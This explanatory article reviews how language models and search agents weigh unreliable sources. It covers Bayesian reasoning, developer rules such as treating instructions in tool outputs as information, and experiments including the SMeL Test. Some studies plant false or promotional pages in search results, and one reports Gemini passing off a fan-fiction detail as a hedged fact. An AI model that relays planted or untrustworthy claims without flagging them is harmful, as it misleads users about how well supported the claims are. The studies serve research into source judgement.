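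A request to summarise a document is similar. If a user uploads a leaflet from the supplement seller and asks for a summary based only on it, the summary should match the leaflet, errors included, because silently correcting its figures would misreport it. The model only needs to make clear that the claims are the leaflet's, for instance with "the leaflet recommends two tablets a day". If the user then asks how many tablets to take, the leaflet's reliability matters again because the question is about health. If the recommended dose is dangerous, the model should add a note outside the summary, even if the user hasn't asked about dosage.

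An unreliable site may also carry the only account of an event. Suppose a warehouse burns down overnight, and the only information about the cause is a post on a site known for false rumours, by someone who reports hearing an explosion. Before reading the post, the model gives an explosion a probability of 20 per cent. It judges that such a post is twice as likely to appear if there was an explosion as if there wasn't. The odds then double from one quarter to one half, and the probability rises to 33 per cent. That is too low for the model to report an explosion as fact, but too high for it to leave the post out, especially if the user lives next door. A suitable answer would be that one unconfirmed post describes an explosion and no other report mentions one.

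The site's overall record is only a starting point, because the claim comes from a person who posted there. The model should also consider how accurate first-hand accounts on the site tend to be and whether the details fit other reports of the fire.

Agreement between weak sources can be useful, but only if they are independent. In the earlier question, option C starts at 40 per cent. If two sites that are each right half the time both name C, and they found their answers separately, each triples the odds and C rises to 86 per cent. If one site copied the other, the copy adds nothing and C should stop at 67 per cent. A model that counts five copies of one page as five separate sources will put C above 99 per cent.

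A model can judge every site's reliability correctly and still mistake copies of one source for independent evidence. To avoid this, it has to notice signs of copying, such as identical phrases, a shared owner, or the same oddly precise figure on every page. Better still, it can trace the figure to its original source and weigh that source once.

### When attribution or a warning is enough

In each of these cases, the model may use the weak source if its answer does not make the claim look better supported than it is. This suggests that the wording is acceptable if a reasonably careful reader would end up about as confident in the claim as the evidence justifies.

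Naming the source is enough when the user asked what the source said, or when readers already know its reputation. Otherwise the name may not help, and it can even mislead. If a supplement seller calls itself an institute, "according to the institute" makes its figure sound more credible than it would with no source. The model needs to include the reason to doubt the figure, which here is that the institute sells magnesium tablets.

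A warning has to be specific to the source. Many chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes, but the notice appears beside figures from both the national health survey and the seller, so it cannot help a reader tell them apart. A model that attaches a caveat to every sentence creates the same problem.

The model also has to repeat the warning wherever it uses the claim. Suppose a research agent notes that the 31 per cent is doubtful and then multiplies it by an adult population of 50 million. If its summary reports 15.5 million magnesium users with no caveat, readers will not know that the number depends on a shop's unsourced figure.

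Even a well-worded warning about a weak source is a poor substitute for a better source that the model has already found or could find with one more search. If its results include a national survey and it instead quotes a seller's figure with a caveat, it is honest about the seller but gives the user a worse answer than it could have. If it has only the seller's figure, and that figure is no better than a guess, it would usually do better to say that it found no reliable figure, because readers may remember the number and forget the caveat.

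### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should be sceptical of unreliable websites but might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. Like the Bayesian standard, this ties trust to reliability, although the passage doesn't specify how much scepticism is enough. The constitution also rejects "watered-down" or "hedge-everything" help, so a Claude model that put a warning on every source would fall short of it too. Anthropic acknowledges on the page introducing the document that Claude's behaviour might not always match these ideals.

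OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is reorganised around five underlying values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This value covers the magnesium example even without a rule about websites, because a model that doubts the seller's figure but states it flatly is not being truthful about its uncertainty.

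According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the earlier August version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant when a claim reaches the model through the user. For example, a user who has read the seller's site might ask why 31 per cent of adults take magnesium tablets. The model would then have the figure without having searched for it, and answering the question directly would endorse it.

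Both companies also have rules about instructions that appear in outside material. Under OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, which the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should treat any instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. Anthropic's constitution contains a similar rule. When instructions conflict, the Model Spec's Chain of Command determines which ones apply (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" in the October version.

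These rules determine whose instructions a model follows, not whose facts it accepts. A model can ignore an instruction on the seller's page to recommend the seller's tablets and still repeat the page's 31 per cent figure as fact.

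## Experiments in which models use sources they have judged unreliable

To test whether a model applies what it knows about source reliability, an experiment has to let the model judge the source itself. The Synthetic Media Literacy Test (SMeL Test) does this by labelling each document only with a web address, such as britannica.com or fanfiction.net. Ahdritz and Kleiman published the test in August 2025 with results for ten language models.

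### How the SMeL Test works

For the test, Ahdritz and Kleiman created 600 fictional US government agencies, famous crimes and natural disasters, and gave each a numerical fact, such as an agency's budget or a disaster's death toll. None of these could have appeared in a model's training data, so a model that gives the matching number has almost certainly copied it from a document.

GPT-4o then wrote documents about them in the style of seven sources. These were, roughly from best to worst, Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the amateur fiction site fanfiction.net, and "Unknown", which meant rambling, conspiratorial text with no author or publisher. In one example, a disability institute's annual budget is $11 billion in the Britannica document, while a character in the fan-fiction story remembers reading that it is $9.5 billion.

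The prompt also contained irrelevant web pages, to imitate real search results. It allowed the model to ignore the documents, but instructed it to "evaluate the quality of sources and discard those that are less trustworthy" if it used them.

In the first task, the only relevant document came from 4chan, fan fiction or the unattributed texts, and the correct response was "I don't know". The second task paired a document from one of the three best sources with one from a worse source that gave a slightly different number, and the model had to give the better source's number. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from two such documents, each of which contained a fact missing from the other. Including the worse source's fact counted as an error.

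The table shows how often five of the models erred when the poor source was fan fiction. The figures for the second and third tasks are averages over the three better sources.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction contradicts a better source | Summary of fan fiction and a better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 26% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7, without reasoning | 100% | 22% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 4% | 38% |
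| o3 | 100% | 5% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 11% | 14% |

In the first task, results were similar for the other two unreliable sources, 4chan and unattributed rants. GPT-4o and o3 repeated the number at least 99 per cent of the time with either source. Gemini repeated it 37 per cent of the time with 4chan and 47 per cent with the rants.

### Why the models did better when sources disagreed

In the second task, a model that could not tell good sources from bad would choose the wrong number about half the time. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did so less than 10 per cent of the time in 23 of their 24 combinations of sources. In the remaining one, where Wikipedia contradicted an unattributed text, o3 chose the wrong number 27.7 per cent of the time. Ahdritz and Kleiman do not explain this result. Even GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, chose the better source's number over the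 fan fiction's about three times in four.

These results make it hard to attribute the first task's failures to ignorance of source quality. The instructions were the same in both tasks, so GPT-4o must have detected some difference in quality between an encyclopaedia and a story. Yet it copied the story's number almost every time the story was its only document. It may have detected the difference from the writing as well as the web address, since the documents also imitated each source's style. Document order also affected some models. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever document came first and GPT-4o often favoured the last, but both made errors in either order.

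The first task also demands more than choosing between two numbers, which only requires a model to decide which source is better. To abstain, the model has to decide that its one source is not good enough and then withhold a number it could easily give. Suppose a model's only information about how many offices an agency has is a 4chan post that gives the number as 212, and such posts are right one time in ten. The most probable single number is 212, but it is wrong nine times in ten, so a model that only looks for the most likely answer will give it when it should say "I don't know".

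Errors rose again in the third task, perhaps because the two facts did not conflict, so a model could include both without comparing the documents. Facts found only in the Reddit document appeared in more than half of the summaries by GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Gemini. Including them may not have been a mistake, because Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy and no other document disputed the facts. It is harder to defend o3's use of fan fiction in about half of its summaries.

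Reasoning models generally did better across the three tasks, but o3 did worse than GPT-4o on summaries in all nine combinations involving 4chan, fan fiction or unattributed text. Its skill at resolving contradictions evidently did not help it decide what to leave out of a summary.

### Two cases from Gemini

Ahdritz and Kleiman also ran the second task on real news. They matched Reuters articles from 2016 and 2017 with articles on the same topics from unreliable sites, producing 413 pairs, and inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt or the brand of a watch. On a sample of 150 questions, Gemini's error rate was 24 per cent. That includes the 22 per cent of questions it answered with "I don't know", so it gave a wrong detail only about 2 per cent of the time.

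When the researchers asked Gemini why it had abstained and whether the documents looked equally reliable, it typically answered that they did not. In one case, the articles gave different colours for Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini said the Reuters document was more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source, but it had still declined to give the colour Reuters reported.

Gemini abstained even though it had judged Reuters the more reliable source, and Ahdritz and Kleiman treat this as a failure to use a correct judgement. It is one under the test's instructions, because discarding the less trustworthy document would have left only Reuters. The Bayesian standard also favours Reuters' answer. Suppose that Reuters is right about shirts 95 per cent of the time and the other site 60 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that there are seven possible colours. Reuters' colour then has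 a probability of about 89 per cent despite the disagreement.

Gemini's caution also has some merit. The matched articles could be up to five days apart, so Powell may have changed his shirt between them, and a news agency's reputation doesn't depend on how it reports clothing. Gemini might also have abstained if given only the Reuters article, but the researchers did not test this. It compared the two sources only when the researchers asked it to. Abstaining withholds a probable answer from the user but avoids repeating an unreliable source's claim. The best reply would have given the colour Reuters reported and mentioned the disagreement, but the instructions allowed only a bare answer.

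The other case shows the gap much more clearly. Gemini was summarising an invented agency from a Wikipedia-style article and a fan-fiction story. In its chain of thought, it wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and that it would use the story's details only if another source corroborated them. None did, but Gemini still wrote in its draft that the agency might run grant programmes for local projects, and its final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

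Here Gemini had identified the source, judged it correctly and had a better document to work from. Yet its summary reduced the warning to the word "may", saying that the agency may administer such programmes. A reader would take this for ordinary uncertainty about the agency's work and have no reason to suspect that the name came from fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman call this a common kind of error for Gemini, but they do not count how often it happened. The story's fact appeared in 25 per cent of all the summaries that paired Wikipedia with fan fiction.

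### Weaknesses of the test

The SMeL Test measures behaviour in detail but provides almost no data on stated judgements. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that every model, when asked separately, could identify the better sources. They do not report what they asked, how many sources or documents they asked about, or how often the models were right. The claim is plausible for Britannica and fanfiction.net, given how closely models agree with experts about famous news outlets. It is less clear what a model could have said about the "Unknown" source, which has no name to recognise. Even a correct ranking would not amount to the judgement that the first task requires.

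According to the paper, models were explicitly instructed to ignore any source that was not unambiguously trustworthy, but the prompt in its appendix is weaker. It only requires them to discard sources that are "less trustworthy", and a model with one relevant document has no better account of the subject to compare it with. Some models may have treated the document as the best available and answered from it. They also had to write "nothing but the answer", so they could not attribute the number to a 4chan post or warn the user about it. The high error rates therefore show how often models gave a bare number instead of "I don't know". In an ordinary conversation, a model might have given the number with a caveat.

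The first task also has no condition in which Britannica is the only source. This hardly matters for GPT-4o and o3, because a model that repeats 99 per cent of a bad source's numbers cannot be discounting them by much. But it leaves Gemini's abstentions ambiguous. Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that models sometimes suspected the information was fictional, and a model that doubts an agency exists might refuse to give its budget whatever the source.

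Synthetic documents also make the sources easier to tell apart. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20 per cent on the synthetic documents to 29 per cent on the real news pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 32 to 43 per cent. The researchers suggest this is because real news articles resemble one another in style. If so, the synthetic results overstate how well models would distinguish two similar-looking news sites.

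Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, marked the answers. Deciding whether a summary contains a particular fact is more error-prone than checking a number against the correct one, and the paper does not report how often the grader agreed with people. The scoring rule would also penalise a summary that mentioned the fact but attributed it to a story.

### Similar tests on later models

The newest models in the SMeL Test date from April 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on models from 2026. Later experiments examine parts of the same problem, and one includes the missing ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models a question with a numerical answer, told them that a real news outlet had given a certain number, and asked again. For every model, the correlation between how much it changed its answer and the outlet's expert rating was at most 0.06. The correlation was 0.03 for both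 GPT-5 and GPT-3.5.

When the prompt told the models to rate the outlet first, the changes in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the experts'. Much of their apparent failure to respond to reliability therefore came from misjudging the outlets. Even a model that applied its ratings perfectly would have a correlation below 1, because the size of a change also depends on how far the outlet's number was from the model's first answer and how sure the model was. So Ashkinaze and colleagues are too strict when they attribute the gap between 0.46 and 1 to models not applying their ratings. On the other hand, the models had just written their ratings down, which should make them easier to apply than judgements from an earlier conversation.

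Models will also copy from a single misleading document when it has no source label. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models five passages per question and told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3 per cent of the time. When one passage contained a planted wrong answer, they answered 41.6 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent of those answers repeated the planted name. This tendency to copy could explain part of the SMeL Test's first result, even if how models judge sources played no role in that part. However, Setiawan's instructions concerned only whether the passages were sufficient, and a passage with a false answer can look sufficient.

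Newer models make an error closer to Gemini's fan-fiction error when the doubtful item is a statistic. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models, including GPT-5.4 and three Claude 4.5 models, a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one scenario, an analyst's estimate of customer retention came with an impossibly narrow confidence interval, the range that should contain the true value. When they showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the flaw at least 95 per cent of the time. But in the discussion, the impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the analyst's estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, averaged over three scenarios.

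Most of these failures look like inattention. In the retention scenario, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15 per cent of its chains of thought, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 29 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 24 per cent. They still endorsed the analyst in 65, 48 and 77 per cent of those cases, respectively, or about 10 to 18 per cent of all runs. In one such run, Sonnet called the interval suspicious but gave the analyst significant weight, and settled on a retention rate of 52 to 55 per cent. The analyst's figure was 49 per cent, while the other sources supported 82 per cent.

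Some of these endorsements may be defensible, since the analyst's method was sound and only the reported interval was impossible. The experiment also tested how models judge a claim rather than a source. Still, like earlier research, this 2026 experiment found models that notice a defect and then give it little weight.

Search agents have a harder task than the models in the SMeL Test, because they must find the better source themselves. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites, then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent and o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 per cent, although the true articles were still available. GPT-5 made about as many searches and page requests per question as before (6.6 compared with 6.5). A small group of people using the same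 search tool scored 93 per cent with the false article present.

These results contrast sharply with o3's low error rates in the second task of the SMeL Test. In that task, o3 was given both documents under the names of well-known sources. The sites in the synthetic web had no reputation for a model to recall, and many questions required facts from several articles. Success at choosing between Britannica and fan fiction is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle unfamiliar websites. The models were not asked to rate the sites, so the results don't show whether they misjudged the false article or judged it correctly and used it anyway.

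Newer models also differ widely from one another. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on search results that included planted pages promoting a product or service. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted item in 31.4 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In a small additional test, Sonnet 4.6 also rejected a legitimate software project in eight of ten searches without planted pages, so a low rate does not necessarily mean good judgement of sources.

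### Contradictions over several turns

The experiments so far mostly involve a single question. In a longer conversation, a retrieval system may keep earlier documents in the context, so good and bad evidence accumulates. Yu, Xing and colleagues examined this situation in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (May 2026) and found that models that acknowledged a contradiction were no more likely to give safe advice afterwards.

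The researchers wrote six conversations of four turns each, on subjects such as vitamin D, cryptocurrency and software security. In the vitamin D conversation, the user first asks about its benefits and then whether high doses are safe without supervision. In the third turn, the user points out that some documents call high doses safe while others warn of kidney damage, and asks which are correct. In the last turn, the user asks for a recommended daily dose. At each turn, the system retrieved five documents and added them to those it already had. The researchers had inserted misleading sentences into 30 per cent of the documents in the collection, and they varied the turns at which these altered documents could appear.

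The main experiment used four small open models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows how often each model acknowledged the contradiction in the third turn and how often an automated judge rated its final recommendation dangerous.

| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction | Dangerous recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |

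Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often and gave the most dangerous advice. Within each model, the danger rate differed by less than 10 percentage points between conversations with and without an acknowledgement.

The measured danger rates are far too high. On a sample of 194 answers, the main judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-3B, rated 41 per cent as dangerous, compared with 15 per cent for the human raters. The judge often wrongly labelled discussions of risks as dangerous advice. Its agreement with human raters had a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human raters had a kappa of 0.66 with each other. A larger judge, with 14 billion parameters, reached only 0.38.

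The measure of acknowledgement was also crude, because it relied on keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41 to 68 per cent of the matches. Excluding that word lowers Qwen2.5-7B's measured rate of acknowledgement from 51 to 21 per cent. Yu and colleagues therefore had people label both acknowledgement and danger in a larger set of 450 pairs of responses. The main finding held in this set. For each of the four models, acknowledging the contradiction changed the rate of dangerous advice by no more than about 2 percentage points.

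Even so, this is only indirect evidence of a knowledge-behaviour gap. The user had just told the model that the documents conflicted, so acknowledging the conflict required little insight. A model can also acknowledge a conflict without judging which document is unreliable, which leaves it no judgement to apply. The four models could write only 120 tokens (roughly 90 words) per answer, which may have cut off some warnings.

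The study also tested a prompt that encouraged the models to express uncertainty about conflicting evidence. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's acknowledgements rose from 51 to 87 per cent, and the share of its recommendations that humans rated dangerous fell from 15 to 8 per cent. Llama-3-8B's acknowledgements rose from 24 to 92 per cent, but the automated judge rated slightly more of its advice dangerous than before. That judge was poor, so the increase may not be real, but there is no sign that the extra acknowledgements made Llama's advice safer.

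## Stated rankings of sources and the rankings shown by choices

To test whether a model's choices follow its own judgements, a researcher has to measure both for the same sources. In one prompt, the researcher asks the model which of two sources is more credible, such as a town's civil registry or an anonymous social media user. In another, the researcher gives the model two equally plausible pieces of information, one attributed to each source, and asks it to choose between them. A model that calls the registry more credible should also tend to accept the registry's version.

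A source preference is a tendency to favour information because of the source named, when the content is the same. A model needs such preferences to apply its judgements of sources, so they are not necessarily a bias. A model that ranks sources confidently when asked but then treats them all alike has a knowledge-behaviour gap.

### Measuring preferences and comparing rankings

Schuster and colleagues built their test from 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and events. The tables in each pair differ in a single value. In one pair, both describe a woman called Sarah Kim, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model answers A or B, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter. They do this once without source names and once with them, and subtract:

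source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources named)

For example, a model might give the date in the first table a probability of 55 per cent without source names, because it slightly favours whatever comes first. If naming the civil registry above that table and a social media user above the other raises the probability to 70 per cent, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers also show every pair in the opposite order. If the registry's date rises from 45 to 62 per cent when its table comes second, the preference is 17 points, and the average is 16. Subtracting the probability without source names and averaging the two orders helps separate a preference for the registry from a habit of choosing the first table. The measure is relative, so the 16 points could reflect trust in the registry, distrust of the user, or some of each.

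For longer lists of sources, Kendall's rank correlation, or tau, measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of sources that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a model's stated ranking, from most to least credible, is a government agency, a newspaper, a private person and a social media user, but its choices put the person above the newspaper. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

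Tau does not account for how much two sources differ in reliability. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau by the same amount whether they are two nearly equal newspapers or a newspaper and an anonymous user. A related measure, Kendall's W, summarises the agreement among many rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement.

### A shared ranking of institutions and individuals

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families of 2024 and 2025. All of them preferred information with a named source to information marked "No source available". Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private people and social media users. The overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals, and rewording the instructions did not change it. Agreement between the models' rankings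 of the four source types, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings.

The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. To check whether the models were just responding to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. A person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects.

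The order of sources stayed the same when the models could answer "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave this answer an average probability below 3 per cent when the tables had no sources, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59 per cent without sources and 46 per cent with them.

A model can rank sources consistently but have only weak preferences between them. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government agency over an unnamed source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4. Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how large the second figure might reasonably be. Suppose the registry is right about dates of birth 95 per cent of the time and the user 80 per cent, their errors are random, and one of the two dates is correct. The odds in the registry's favour are 19 to 1 divided by 4 to 1, or 4.75 to 1, which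 is a probability of about 83 per cent. For a model with no view of its own about the date, that would be a preference of 33 points. These accuracies are only illustrative, but a preference of 3.4 points would fit a registry that is barely more accurate than the user.

### Asking directly

The researchers then asked the same models to compare sources without any tables, using 20 wordings such as "Who should one believe more?". The questions covered 15 contrasts, including government agencies against newspapers and older people against younger ones, which gave 195 combinations of model and contrast. In 139, the model favored the same source when asked directly as when choosing, but significantly more strongly when asked. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when choosing.

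The 139 cases are weak evidence of a gap. In the example above, if a model were certain that the registry is more credible than the user, its stated preference would be the maximum of 50 points. Its choices should still favour the registry by only 33 points, because a less credible source is sometimes right. The choices also depend on how much more credible the registry is, which the direct question does not measure.

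A reversal is harder to explain this way, because the model's choices contradict its stated order. But many of the reversals probably concern differences that matter little. The four types of source form six pairs and there were 13 models, so at most 78 of the 195 combinations can compare two types of source. The rest include contrasts such as young versus old and male versus female. Schuster and colleagues report that the reversals tended to occur in models whose choices had differed from the others'. In their example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured young people over old people when choosing, and both favoured old people when asked.

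Such a reversal would matter little to a user because neither order is obviously correct, the original preference was weak, and a stranger's age is poor evidence of whether a date of birth is right. A model that called a government registry more credible and then favoured an anonymous account would be much more worrying. The 38 cases therefore show that stated and revealed preferences can be opposite, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a model contradicts an important judgement.

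The models agreed with one another more in their stated rankings of sources than in the rankings shown by their choices (W of 0.77 versus 0.59 across the contrasts). This may be because a direct question brings out a conventional answer that all of them learned from similar text, while the choices also reflect each model's quirks.

### Repetition overturns the ranking

The contradictions were much larger when Schuster and colleagues repeated the less credible claim. They set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The accompanying table shows how far each presentation moved the models' average source preference, compared with presenting a single table from each source.

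| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| In two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| In one table, naming two users | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched from the government's claim to the social media claim when it appeared in two social media tables, even when both tables came from the same user. They stayed with the government's claim when a single table named two social media users.

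Following two different users over a registry can be reasonable. Suppose their accounts are independent and each user is right 80 per cent of the time. If only two dates are possible, their agreement gives odds of 16 to 1 for their date, nearly as strong as the registry's 19 to 1 for its own. With many possible dates, two users would rarely make the same mistake by chance, so the model should prefer their date. The first row of the table is therefore not clearly an error.

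In the second row, a user who posts the same table twice has supplied no new evidence, so the change should have been zero, but it was almost as large as with two users. Two users agree in both the first and third rows, yet the models responded very differently to the same evidence in these two layouts. They seem to have been influenced much more by how often the text appeared than by how many people supported it.

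A search assistant could easily face this situation, because one press release or rumour may appear on many websites. The tables in the experiment were exact copies, which software could remove before the model saw them. Copies on the web usually differ in wording and layout, so they are harder to detect.

Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The instruction strengthened the original preferences, and in the Qwen models it reduced the effect of one user's repetition more than that of two users agreeing, as it should. But in most cases it did not fully restore the original ranking, though it did in the largest Llama model. Fine-tuning, which the researchers tried on Gemma 3 4B, worked better.

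All these models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A reasoning model might detect that the same username appeared twice, so the effect may not be the same size in newer systems.

### News outlets, journals and shops

Tests with invented source names show how models treat types of source, but users of search assistants see real sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on real news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. Most of the models were small open ones, and the others included GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano.

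In the direct test, the model ranked two outlets by their journalistic standards, two journals by the quality of their papers, or two shops by their quality and reliability. In the indirect test, it acted as an editor choosing between two short articles on the same event, a lecturer choosing between two paraphrases of one research abstract, or a buyer choosing between two listings for the same product at the same price. The researchers varied the source names and the order.

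Agreement between the direct and indirect rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, varied widely across models and types of source. The models also expressed stronger preferences when asked than they showed when choosing. Khan and colleagues measured the strength of preferences as the standard deviation of the percentage of comparisons each source won, which is 0 if every source wins half the time and about 29 if the model always follows one fixed ranking.

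| Model | News outlets, when asked | News outlets, when choosing | Shops, when asked | Shops, when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.3 | 4.1 | 16.6 | 0.0 |

Some narrowing is expected with news, because the two articles differed in wording and the model may have thought one better written. That can't explain the result for shops, because the product, price and description were identical and the shop's name was the only relevant difference between the listings. Ministral 8B ranked the shops almost perfectly consistently when asked about their quality and reliability, but treated them almost identically when it had to choose a listing on those same grounds. It may have picked the same position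 every time, which would give each shop half the wins once the order was reversed. Either way, its stated judgement had almost no influence on its choice. The result concerns which shops a model buys from, not whose facts it accepts, but it is one of the clearest examples of the gap between stated rankings and those shown by choices.

In one version of the news test, Khan and colleagues replaced the outlets' names with their number of followers on X. Some models favoured outlets with fewer followers, while others favoured those with more. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked, but favoured those with more when it chose articles. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested favoured popular sources, so the effect of popularity appears to depend on the models and the task. Some models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on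 whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. By contrast, the models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which measures how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

Many of the preferences changed sensibly with the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 per cent of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but 19 per cent when they were about computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97 per cent for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. A single overall rating misses these differences, which may account for some of the disagreement between the direct and indirect rankings.

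The models did not always recognise a source under another name, either. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time under its usual name, but only 53 per cent under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. A model that fails to apply its stated ranking of a source in this way may not have connected the handle with the organisation.

### Instructions to ignore the source

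Khan and colleagues also gave the models real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same stories. For each event, the model picked one of three articles to publish. Hiding or swapping the outlets' names changed the selections substantially, and the models picked right-leaning articles more often when they appeared under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, while the smaller ones often showed little preference.

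In another condition, the names stayed visible, but the prompt told the model to ignore preconceptions about particular outlets and judge only the article. This instruction changed the selections little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

Models can follow other instructions about how to choose. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to select sellers on Amazon, it took the cheapest offer 48 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent when told to prioritise price. It may be easier for a model to add a visible criterion such as price than to remove the influence of a name it has already read. A developer who wants a model to disregard a source could therefore hide the name instead of relying on an instruction, but this would also remove information the model needs when reliability matters.

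### Search agents choosing products, hotels and papers

In these experiments, researchers chose both items and made them as similar as possible. In a real search, the agent decides what to search for, and the results differ in many ways. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this setting with 12 agents, several running on 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers. They searched the live web, saw the titles, snippets and addresses of up to ten results at a time, and selected which results to show the user. They could not open any page.

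A separate language model, which did not see the addresses or source names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. On a sample of results, it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Song and colleagues then compared results from different websites that met exactly the same requirements. They placed each result in every position in the list so that no website gained from appearing near the top. They then scored each website with a method similar to chess ratings, which accounts for the strength of each website's competitors. A score of +10 means the agent would select the website's results 10 percentage points more often than those of an average website.

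All 12 agents favoured some websites and avoided others in every domain, and they mostly agreed on which. Every agent favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia. For GPT-5.6 Luna, Walmart scored +24, Booking.com +15 and the research archive arXiv +28, while Facebook scored −42 in hotel searches.

The agents also passed over better results. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one result met exactly one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. When both results came from websites the agent neither favoured nor avoided, it chose the worse one 19 per cent of the time (the median across agents and domains). This median rose to 68 per cent when the worse result came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website, and fell to 2 per cent when the websites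 were reversed.

An agent's preference for some websites may serve the user, so the 68 per cent does not measure the share of users who got a worse product because of an agent's prejudice. Among the 20 most frequent websites in the shopping searches, agents mostly avoided YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. In the searches for papers, they mostly avoided Medium, Reddit and YouTube. Someone who wants to buy a shirt may prefer a shop's listing to a Facebook post that mentions one more of the right features. The judging model checked the stated requirements, and few people think to state that the result should be from a shop. Consistent with this, most agents made more of these choices when the better result came from an avoided website than when the worse one came from a favoured website. The preference for Booking.com over Expedia is harder to defend this way, since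 both sell hotel rooms.

### Hiding and swapping the labels

Song and colleagues also tested how much of the preference depends on the label. They gave 11 of the agents the same lists of results with and without addresses and website names. Restoring these labels raised the average score of favoured websites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided websites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 agents, the address alone accounted for more than 80 per cent of the change.

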